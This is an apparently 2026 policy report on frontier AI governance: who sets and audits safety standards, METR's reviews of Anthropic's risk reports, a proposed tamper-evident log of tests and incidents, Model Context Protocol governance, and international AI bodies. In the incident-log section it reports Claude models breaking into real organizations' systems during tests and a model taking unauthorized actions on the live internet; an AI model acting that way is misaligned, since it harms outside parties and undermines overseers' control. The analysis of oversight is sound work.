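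Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips won't remain a chokepoint, because developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer. Aarne and Petrie answer that better methods also help whoever has the most chips, so controls on large data centres would still cover the most capable models. Those models could help defend against weaker ones. This argument is less convincing for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because a vaccine takes far longer to produce and distribute than a software update.

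## Who should write and enforce AI safety standards?

Chips could block the training of a large model until it had passed certain safety tests, but someone would have to choose the tests and judge the results. Several organizations divide this work for website certificates. The table compares who does each of four jobs for certificates and for frontier AI.

| Job | Website certificates | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
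|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | The CA/Browser Forum, with stricter rules from browser makers | Mostly the developers, plus EU law, a code of practice and formal standards bodies |
| Auditing | Audit firms that the authorities hire | Private evaluators and government institutes, mostly by invitation |
| Publishing the evidence | Public certificate logs and incident reports | Developers and evaluators, often after the developer has removed sensitive material |
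| Refusing those who fail | Browser makers | Nobody routinely |

### Who writes the rules now

Each leading developer publishes a framework that lists dangerous abilities a model might have and the safeguards it would then need. The developer can also change it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's models and describes new thresholds for two of the dangers, automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold it set when it knew less, but a certificate authority cannot rewrite Chrome's policy before its own audit.

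Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objects that the company's framework no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He adds that a second, weaker framework contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful while nobody knows the right thresholds, but it leaves outside auditors checking promises the company can withdraw.

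The European Union has gone further in writing rules for developers. Its AI Act puts legal duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The code calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models unless the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

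Formal standards bodies have concentrated on how companies manage AI. A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard for AI, without anyone testing whether its models are dangerous. DigiNotar's auditors similarly favored procedures over technology.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites datasets of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and over 200 American laws and regulations. It finds that companies don't know which ones to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. This confusion also makes it easier for a developer to pick the least demanding standard.

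Government institutes do some of the auditing. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models and sometimes publishes what it finds, but it can't stop a release.

No institution regularly has the job of blocking AI models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers and to have a model restricted or withdrawn in the EU, but it has to make a case against each one. In the United States, the Commerce Department stopped two models in June by stretching export control law, and Congress hasn't passed either of the bills that would create a proper procedure for doing so.

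### Who could play the browser's part?

Browsers refuse an unlogged certificate by default, without anyone first having to show that it is dangerous. A browser maker also loses little by refusing a certificate authority, because most websites can get a certificate from another one.

Cloud providers are well placed to do the same for AI. Many developers train and run their models in Amazon, Microsoft or Google data centres, and a provider could ask for a recent outside evaluation before renting them large numbers of chips. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google makes frontier models itself. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic has also made $500 billion in computing deals. A provider that turned away a customer of that size would lose far more than Google did when it stopped trusting Entrust.

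Large buyers could refuse to pay for models that nobody has audited. New York City has tried something like this by law, with poor results. Employers there may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year, as Faveri and colleagues describe. Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law left employers largely free to decide whether it applied to their software.

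Buyers also have no influence over a model that its developer uses only for research, and they sometimes press developers to be less safe. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei counts Anthropic's clash with the Department of War among the costly things the company did for safety.

Insurers have a financial reason to examine risks carefully, but only up to the limit of the policy. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. If the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected cost is only $1 million a year, so the premium will be about a thousandth of the expected damage. Insurance therefore suits common, moderate harms, such as a faulty agent deleting a customer's records, much better than catastrophes.

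Only regulators can enforce standards against a developer that owns its data centres and sells nothing. A law could copy the browser's default by forbidding the use of any frontier model without a recent report from an approved evaluator. Officials would check that the report existed and met the minimum requirements, which would give them less room for favoritism than deciding whether a model was dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, by contrast, a model stays available until the Secretary of Commerce finds a danger. A default rule would be only as good as the evaluations behind it, though, and audits can miss serious weaknesses, as they did at DigiNotar before it was hacked.

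### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has done some of the most detailed outside evaluations of frontier developers. On 20 October 2026 it published a review of the part of Anthropic's August report on the danger that models act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low.

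Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. Anthropic's comments led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions.

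The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Limited ability will also protect people less as models improve, so the reviewers' agreement is only mildly reassuring.

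Anthropic left the review intact, but it had withheld some examples from the public version of its own report. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who can't see the examples can't judge how strongly they support that conclusion.

METR's access has varied with what Anthropic chose to give. When METR reviewed a report on sabotage by AI models in 2025, it read an internal team's draft critique, received written answers and interviewed key employees. For its evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

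Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), promising a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

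Two further METR reports, both from 5 November, drew on much more internal data, and one was extensively redacted. That report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

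Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example of information that outsiders had lacked. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

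The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Reaching that conclusion would have been much harder from the public report alone.

Deeper access therefore made METR's opinion better informed, but the public could see less of the evidence behind it. That makes the evaluator's independence more important, because readers have to take more on trust.

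### Auditors who depend on the company

METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 without pay, so it had less reason to please the developer than DigiNotar's paid auditors had to please DigiNotar. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the company's permission to see anything that isn't public.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR, and the two organizations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

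Gyges's point about revocable authority, made in September, still holds even though Anthropic has since given up its veto. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. But those supervisors have legal authority, and a bank can't remove them after a critical report.

METR's published work suggests that its ties haven't made it timid. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers an earlier report from February 2026, concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Still, a system shouldn't depend on every evaluator being willing to displease the developer hosting it, and under the FRONTIER Act developers would hire their own verifiers.

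There is good evidence that changing who picks and pays the auditor helps. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a common fund. Other inspectors rechecked a sample of the auditors' readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely than those hired by factories to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

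A regulator could charge developers a fee and assign evaluators in the same way. Rechecking would be harder than it is for chimney smoke, where two working instruments should agree, because two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is hiding its abilities. There are also few qualified evaluators. Anthropic works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and Accenture, a consulting firm whose business includes helping customers use Claude. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

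Evaluating several companies together would make comparisons easier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, looking at the risks from AI agents the companies use internally. If three companies hand over a type of evidence and the fourth refuses, the evaluator can learn something from the refusal.

### A public log of tests and incidents

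A log like the ones for certificates could record each test run on an AI model, who ran it, which version of the rules applied and what went wrong later. Nobody could secretly rewrite old entries, so a developer couldn't quietly lower a threshold or drop a bad result that it had already logged.

Some results would have to stay secret, but a developer could still commit to them by logging a fingerprint made with a hash function. If the only possible results were "pass" and "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. The developer would therefore add a long random number to the result before hashing it. Later it could give the result and the number to a regulator, who would recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody had changed the result since it was logged.

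The log would also have to stop developers from recording only their successes. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing a test by luck. A developer that runs the test five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one pass, and could log only that one. To prevent this, developers could log each planned test before running it, as medical researchers register their trials. Anyone reading the log could then ask about a planned test that has no result.

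Incidents are harder because nobody plans them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems during tests of the models' hacking abilities. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

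The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other cases as serious. A log couldn't have revealed the January incident before anyone at Anthropic knew about it, but it would have shown the delay between the incident and its discovery. That delay is a useful measure of how well a company monitors its own models.

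A log would also preserve each explanation a company gives. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error, and later walked the letter back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) instead attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models, one of which is a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

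Other organizations should be able to add entries, because a developer may not know about an incident or may prefer not to mention it. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests.

Safeguards can also fail without a dramatic incident. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a gap in filtering that lasted 11 months before the company disclosed it in its August report. A monthly log entry stating that the filters were on would have been worthless if nobody had measured whether they were running. The system that runs the filters would need to generate the entry and include a count of the conversations checked. Anyone who compared that count with the total number of conversations could then have noticed the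 gap.

Much of the detail would have to stay confidential. A list of the questions that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen would help a terrorist. Developers could train on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, which would ruin the test. The victim of a break-in needs time to repair its systems before anyone publicly describes the weakness.

The two main reasons Anthropic gives for secrecy are that some information would help malicious people and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The law should treat these differently. Instructions for causing harm may need to stay secret indefinitely, but a company's commercial secrets lose value as its competitors catch up, so their protection could expire after a year or two. A regulator should see both kinds from the start. Secrets about training are hard to classify because they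 are commercially sensitive but could also help a less careful developer build a dangerous model sooner.

Governments already collect some of this information privately. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, which is due to publish anonymous summaries from 2027. The EU's code of practice also asks developers to report serious incidents to the Commission. Yearly summaries can reveal trends, but they don't let a customer check the history of a particular model. Developers will have little reason to log anything embarrassing unless someone refuses to use models with missing entries.

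### Open committees and small groups

Standards for AI agents are already forming around the Model Context Protocol, the common method for connecting AI systems to outside tools. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the internet, examining who can change the rules and who can remove the people in charge.

In the IETF's open working groups, participants often hum to show support for a proposal. The chair judges whether there is rough consensus and makes sure the group has dealt with objections. A nominating committee of ten randomly drawn volunteers fills most senior positions, usually for two-year terms. A person can qualify for the draw by attending three of the past five meetings. If 20 qualified participants sign a petition, a second randomly drawn committee can remove a leader by a three-quarters vote.

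Filling the ten seats at random makes it hard for one company to win a majority. A company that employed 20% of the volunteers would have only about a 0.6% chance of getting six or more seats. The IETF also limits how many members can come from one employer. But random selection reproduces any imbalance among the volunteers. If the large technology companies together employed 70% of them, those companies would have about an 85% chance of holding a majority between them.

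The IETF has such imbalances. Companies pay some employees to take part full-time, and the most influential 10% of authors wrote between 32% and 42% of the draft documents from 2010 to 2019. Critics also say its confrontational style drives away non-profit organizations.

The Model Context Protocol's top-level governance is much less open. The protocol belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which manages many open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation's charter allows at most eight top-tier members, each with a seat on the governing board. The next tier shares one seat, and the lower tiers have none. The same eight members have held the top-tier places since the foundation began: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter.

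Two lead maintainers have the final say over the protocol, and they hold their positions for life. Six core maintainers work under them on its technical direction. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the project's governance, so they would have to propose any reform that made them easier to remove.

Other Linux Foundation projects are governed differently. Active contributors to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, elect its seven-member steering committee. PyTorch, a widely used tool for building AI models, has a lead maintainer with similar powers, but a large majority of the core maintainers can dismiss that person. Bucknall and colleagues worry that the Model Context Protocol's leaders could favor their employers' products, or neglect a security measure that their employers didn't want, and users would have no formal way to remove them. They don't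 accuse anyone at the project of abusing their position.

### Fixing security late

The internet's designers left out many protections because they expected a small community of researchers who trusted each other. In November 1988 a student's self-copying program disabled more than 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those connected. Adding protections later was slow. HTTPS, for example, took a long time to spread.

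The Model Context Protocol has begun to have similar problems. In March 2025 its developers added an optional way for a server to control who could connect. Many server operators couldn't set it up correctly, and a later study found a flaw in 96.6% of the servers tested that used this kind of access control. The developers introduced a better method that November but kept the old one as a fallback so existing connections would keep working.

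In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported a deeper problem. When an AI application starts one of these servers on a user's computer, the official software passes a command from the settings file straight to the operating system, so anyone who can change the settings can run any program they choose. One proposed fix would have allowed only verified servers to start, but would have broken the way every existing server of this type launches. Anthropic replied that the protocol relies on the settings being trustworthy and that each application's developer is responsible for protecting them.

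Bucknall and colleagues argue that such fixes get harder to make as more people depend on the protocol. They don't claim to have shown that the protocol is already less secure than it should be. Attackers can also trick the AI models themselves with hidden instructions, and no change to the protocol would fully prevent that.

This history also supports the use of small groups. The protocol's first method of access control was replaced by a better one after eight months, far less time than encryption took to spread across the web. A few people who care about security can put it first without waiting for thousands of others to agree, and they can keep a fast-growing design coherent. But a small group can move quickly without lifetime appointments, and the project's rules set no time limit on this concentration of power, apart from the three-year veto. Unhappy users could copy the code and start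 a rival, though most of the companies that might support one already back the existing protocol.

Companies that write an internet protocol want it to work because they all use it, but a strict AI safety standard can delay the products of the companies that write it. Small expert groups could still write the tests and update them quickly, but outsiders should be able to dismiss the groups' members, and a developer shouldn't be able to veto the threshold at which its own model fails.

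## Could rival states share control, or would the system split?

A safety standard that binds only American developers doesn't limit what Chinese developers do, and vice versa. Rival governments would therefore have to share some control of AI, or each control its own part. On the internet, they have kept a common root for domain names, even when they distrusted the country where its administrators are based.

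### Why nobody has replaced the common root

In 2001 New.net began selling names in about 20 top-level domains of its own, including .shop. The common root didn't list them, so New.net had to persuade internet providers to add its domains to their resolvers, or users to install extra software. When ICANN added a different .shop to the common root in 2016, resolvers around the world used ICANN's version.

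Russia, which has far more power than a start-up, created a national domain name system under a 2019 law, and Russian internet providers have had to use it since 2021. The system has its own copy of the data that resolvers need, so names could keep working inside Russia if foreign servers stopped answering. Ukraine's request to remove .ru shows why Moscow might want that protection. But the Russian system mostly gives the same answers as the common root, because Russians want to reach foreign sites and be reached from abroad. The government can already censor websites with filtering equipment on Russian networks, so it has little to gain from a separate root.

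Kurtis Lindqvist, ICANN's chief executive, told AFP in *'Splinternets' threat to be avoided, says web address controller* (2025) that separate address systems could make connecting across them expensive or impossible. He had an interest in saying so, because some proposals for a UN review the next month would have taken address management away from ICANN.

The review did not change ICANN's role. In December 2025 the General Assembly reaffirmed its support for multistakeholder governance of the internet and made the Internet Governance Forum, an annual discussion meeting, permanent. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former ICANN board member, notes in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* that more than a dozen states were unhappy with the text. A different vote would have embarrassed ICANN but couldn't by itself have transferred control of the root, because ICANN's position depends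 on contracts and on everyone continuing to use the same root, and the UN controls neither.

### How litigation paralysed an address registry

AFRINIC, based in Mauritius, records which networks in Africa and the Indian Ocean hold which internet addresses. From 2013 it issued 6,291,456 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company run by Lu Heng, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*. These are IPv4 addresses, an older type that is now scarce, and at an illustrative price of $20 each they would be worth about $126 million.

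After an audit in 2020, AFRINIC decided that Cloud Innovation wasn't using the addresses for the purposes it had given, as Curran explains in *Status of AFRINIC*. The registry planned to take them back after giving customers time to move. Cloud Innovation disputed its authority to do so, and in 2021 got a court order blocking the recovery. It also tried to freeze the registry's bank accounts. AFRINIC says the lawsuits have cost it millions of dollars.

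A quorum rule made the crisis much worse. In 2022 the board had too few directors left to make decisions, so it couldn't call the meeting where members would elect new ones. The chief executive's contract ended that November. Curran (2024), in *Global RIR Update*, reports that several people unsuccessfully asked the court to appoint temporary directors. In September 2023 the court appointed a receiver to take charge. If the bylaws had let directors stay until their successors took office, the board might have avoided this deadlock.

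The receiver held an election in June 2025. ISPA's *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025) reports that members had to supply notarised proof of their authority to vote online, but the election still failed. The Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025) argues that control of the new board had by then become the real issue. In July, Cloud Innovation asked the court to wind up AFRINIC, arguing that only liquidation could protect the networks it served. Members elected a board in September, and Cloud Innovation challenged that election.

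AFRINIC still hasn't fully recovered. Its board has chosen a chief executive, Mike Silber, who starts on 1 January 2027, more than four years after the last one left. The board needed the receiver's consent for the appointment (Domain Brief, *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer*). The receiver was still in place in mid-November, when Nkosi (2026) described the latest dispute in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*. Mauritius's company register has listed Cloud Innovation as a full member since October, which could let it vote on directors. A June 2025 court order supports the entry, but that month the court also called the company "simply a resource member", meaning one that holds addresses. The receiver has demanded that the registrar remove the entry.

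The court may hear the winding-up case in February 2027. CircleID got that date from an unnamed judge, and no published order confirms it.

The receiver has continued to approve new addresses, and AFRINIC scheduled a meeting in Cape Town on 18 November to discuss six policy proposals (AFRINIC, 2026). Existing addresses still work because networks don't consult the registry each time they send data. An interruption at an AI inspection agency would be more serious, since a few months without inspections might be long enough to hide a training run.

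AFRINIC was easy to sue because it is an ordinary company under Mauritian law. Organizations created by treaty normally have immunity from the host country's courts, which would prevent this kind of paralysis. But people wronged by such an organization would have even less recourse than ICANN's critics do. The host country could also still obstruct the organization in other ways. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the UN General Assembly moved to Geneva to hear him.

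### Three designs for sharing power over AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four linked institutions, based largely on nuclear controls. *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer) calls for a single narrow body that borrows from ICANN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2025) opposes a central body and recommends expanding the existing network of overlapping bodies.

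| | Belfield's international agency | Bayer's narrow body | Kerry and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States, starting with allies that have AI safety institutes | States, companies, researchers and civil society, equally represented | Different in each body |
| Voting | On the IAEA model, a board of 35 states that decides most matters by simple majority | States have a veto over basic standards, but not over enforcement | Each body's own rules |
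| Powers | Setting standards, monitoring and eventually inspecting data centres | Removing models from a registry | Mostly advice, shared testing and voluntary codes |
| Host country | The IAEA's is Austria | Not named, though the EU would launch it | None for the network as a whole |

Belfield would start with national laws. Companies would tell their government before any training run above a threshold, currently 10²⁶ operations, and might later need its approval. An international agency would align these laws and check that countries applied them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its system. The United States, its allies and private companies would also train frontier models in a joint project.

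Belfield argues that inspectors can count AI equipment, in reply to critics who object that software can't be counted the way uranium can. Belfield adds that this equipment comes from fewer suppliers than nuclear technology does. Each of the dual-use goods under nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many stages of the AI supply chain have one to three.

Other critics call the IAEA a failure. Belfield disagrees, noting that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. But membership is weak evidence of restraint. North Korea left the agency in 1994 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, then tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

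The plan's terms for China are a more serious problem. China would have to accept inspections to get chips that Washington already restricts, while the United States and its allies built the most powerful models together. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the joint project's last phase. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was unequal too, but it promised the countries without bombs help with nuclear power. Belfield's agency would also share benefits, but China might prefer to make its own chips. Once it could make enough of them, withholding chips would no longer be an effective penalty.

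Bayer relies on a different chokepoint, the application programming interface (API) through which customers' software reaches a hosted model. Her proposed organization would keep a registry of the APIs for high-risk models and remove any that broke its rules. It would ask ICANN to create a top-level domain, .aiapi, for registered APIs. A rapid-response unit could meet within hours. The organization's mandate would exclude subjects such as privacy and bias, on which governments are unlikely to agree.

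A developer could avoid the registry by offering its model at an unregistered address, using it only internally or publishing the weights. Bayer acknowledges the first two gaps but expects public pressure to help. Public pressure works on companies that care about their reputation, but those are not the most worrying ones. Removal from the registry would matter much more if cloud providers refused to run unregistered models, as browsers refuse unlogged certificates. The plan could also harm ICANN, because .aiapi would bring it closer to deleting names as a punishment, which it refused to do when Ukraine asked.

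Kerry and colleagues think AI changes too fast for one central body to govern. They describe how Japan raised the subject in 2016 at the G7, a group of rich democracies. The OECD, a larger group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in 2019, and the G20 based a declaration on them. If one forum stalls, others can continue, much as internet traffic can be rerouted when a cable breaks.

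That comparison also shows the design's weakness, because a developer could likewise go around a strict regulator by moving to a more lenient country. A network can spread ideas and test results quickly, but nobody in it could stop a dangerous training run everywhere. Kerry and colleagues concede that larger groups of countries will find less common ground, and that limits on military AI depend on the United States and China agreeing first.

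### What exists in 2026

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) names China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The United States hasn't signed.

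Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sets out the treaty's terms. The organization will have a Council, in which every member has a seat, and a Secretariat in Shanghai. It is meant to align members' AI strategies and technical standards, help poorer countries develop AI and encourage open-source work. It covers only civilian AI, and its listed functions don't include inspections. Any state may apply to join, and members can leave with a year's notice. Companies may contribute money if the Council approves, so the organization could take money from developers whose standards it helps write.

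The Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two thirds of the members present and voting. Two thirds of all members must attend. If all 37 signatories ratified the treaty, 25 could hold a meeting and 17 of them could pass a decision, which is less than half the membership. For the original 29, Magliveras puts the number needed at 13, but it would be 14 if nobody abstained. The treaty comes into force after three ratifications. With three members, two could meet, and if one abstained, the other could decide alone.

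The UN's own bodies include almost everyone but have even less power. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio co-chair its scientific panel of 40 experts, formed in February 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July, and a second session is due in 2027. CircleID reports 368 requests to speak at the first round of online consultations alone, which would take over 18 hours at three minutes each. Magliveras thinks these bodies can't produce binding rules.

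The United States voted against appointing the panel's members. Later that month Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Washington still seeks to control AI abroad, but it objects to sharing that control. Its June order cut off Anthropic's foreign users, and its November chip rule covers data centres around the world.

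National AI institutes are the most technically capable part of the current system. In 2024, several governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, agreed to link their institutes in a network. China isn't a member, although it signed the declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023 and has a domestic network of universities and research institutes.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of any model above a computing threshold and let a network of AI safety institutes pause the model's development if the risks were unacceptable. But the proposals it reviews put the lowest threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. It also cites the British institute's statement that its tests can't certify a system as safe. The treaty would therefore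 have to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear, and a developer's home government would have to obey a pause it disagreed with.

### Two blocs or one body?

A single organization couldn't easily overrule either superpower. Imagine that 100 countries join, and 40 vote with the United States, 40 with China and 20 independently. If decisions require a two-thirds majority, neither bloc can win without votes from the other, since it can gather at most 60. Under simple majority rule, either bloc could win with 11 of the independents, but the losing side would still control much of the world's frontier AI and could ignore the decision or leave. So even a single organization would depend on a deal between the two powers, although it could add neutral inspectors and give other countries a voice.

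Rivals have inspected each other before without a shared body. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. For 13 years, each country stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other, and no third country had a vote.

Arms control agreements can end quickly. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. Inspections under New START, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. AI is also harder to inspect than missiles, because a forbidden training run and a permitted one can use identical chips.

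Two blocs with mutual inspection still seem more plausible than one shared body with real powers. The arrangement needs the consent of only two governments, which together have authority over nearly all the leading developers. Each side could also choose inspectors it trusted. The case for two blocs would weaken if more countries built frontier models, because every pair of them would need its own inspections, while a shared agency could inspect each country once. Neither arrangement looks close to happening. The World AI Cooperation Organization attracted signatures quickly, but it requires its members to give up very little.

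A two-bloc agreement would leave other countries' developers uncontrolled unless one of the powers could restrain them, perhaps by withholding chips. It also wouldn't stop either government from misusing AI at home or cutting off its own allies. The two might agree to keep the best models from everyone else. A shared body would give smaller countries more protection against this, but it would have no authority over states that stayed out. If the United States stayed out, the body would have no authority over most of the leading models. It also wouldn't cover military AI if it followed the Shanghai treaty. Neither arrangement could recall model weights that people had already downloaded.

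Other countries could join a two-power agreement later. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, then opened it to all countries. More than 100 signed, but France and China refused and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.
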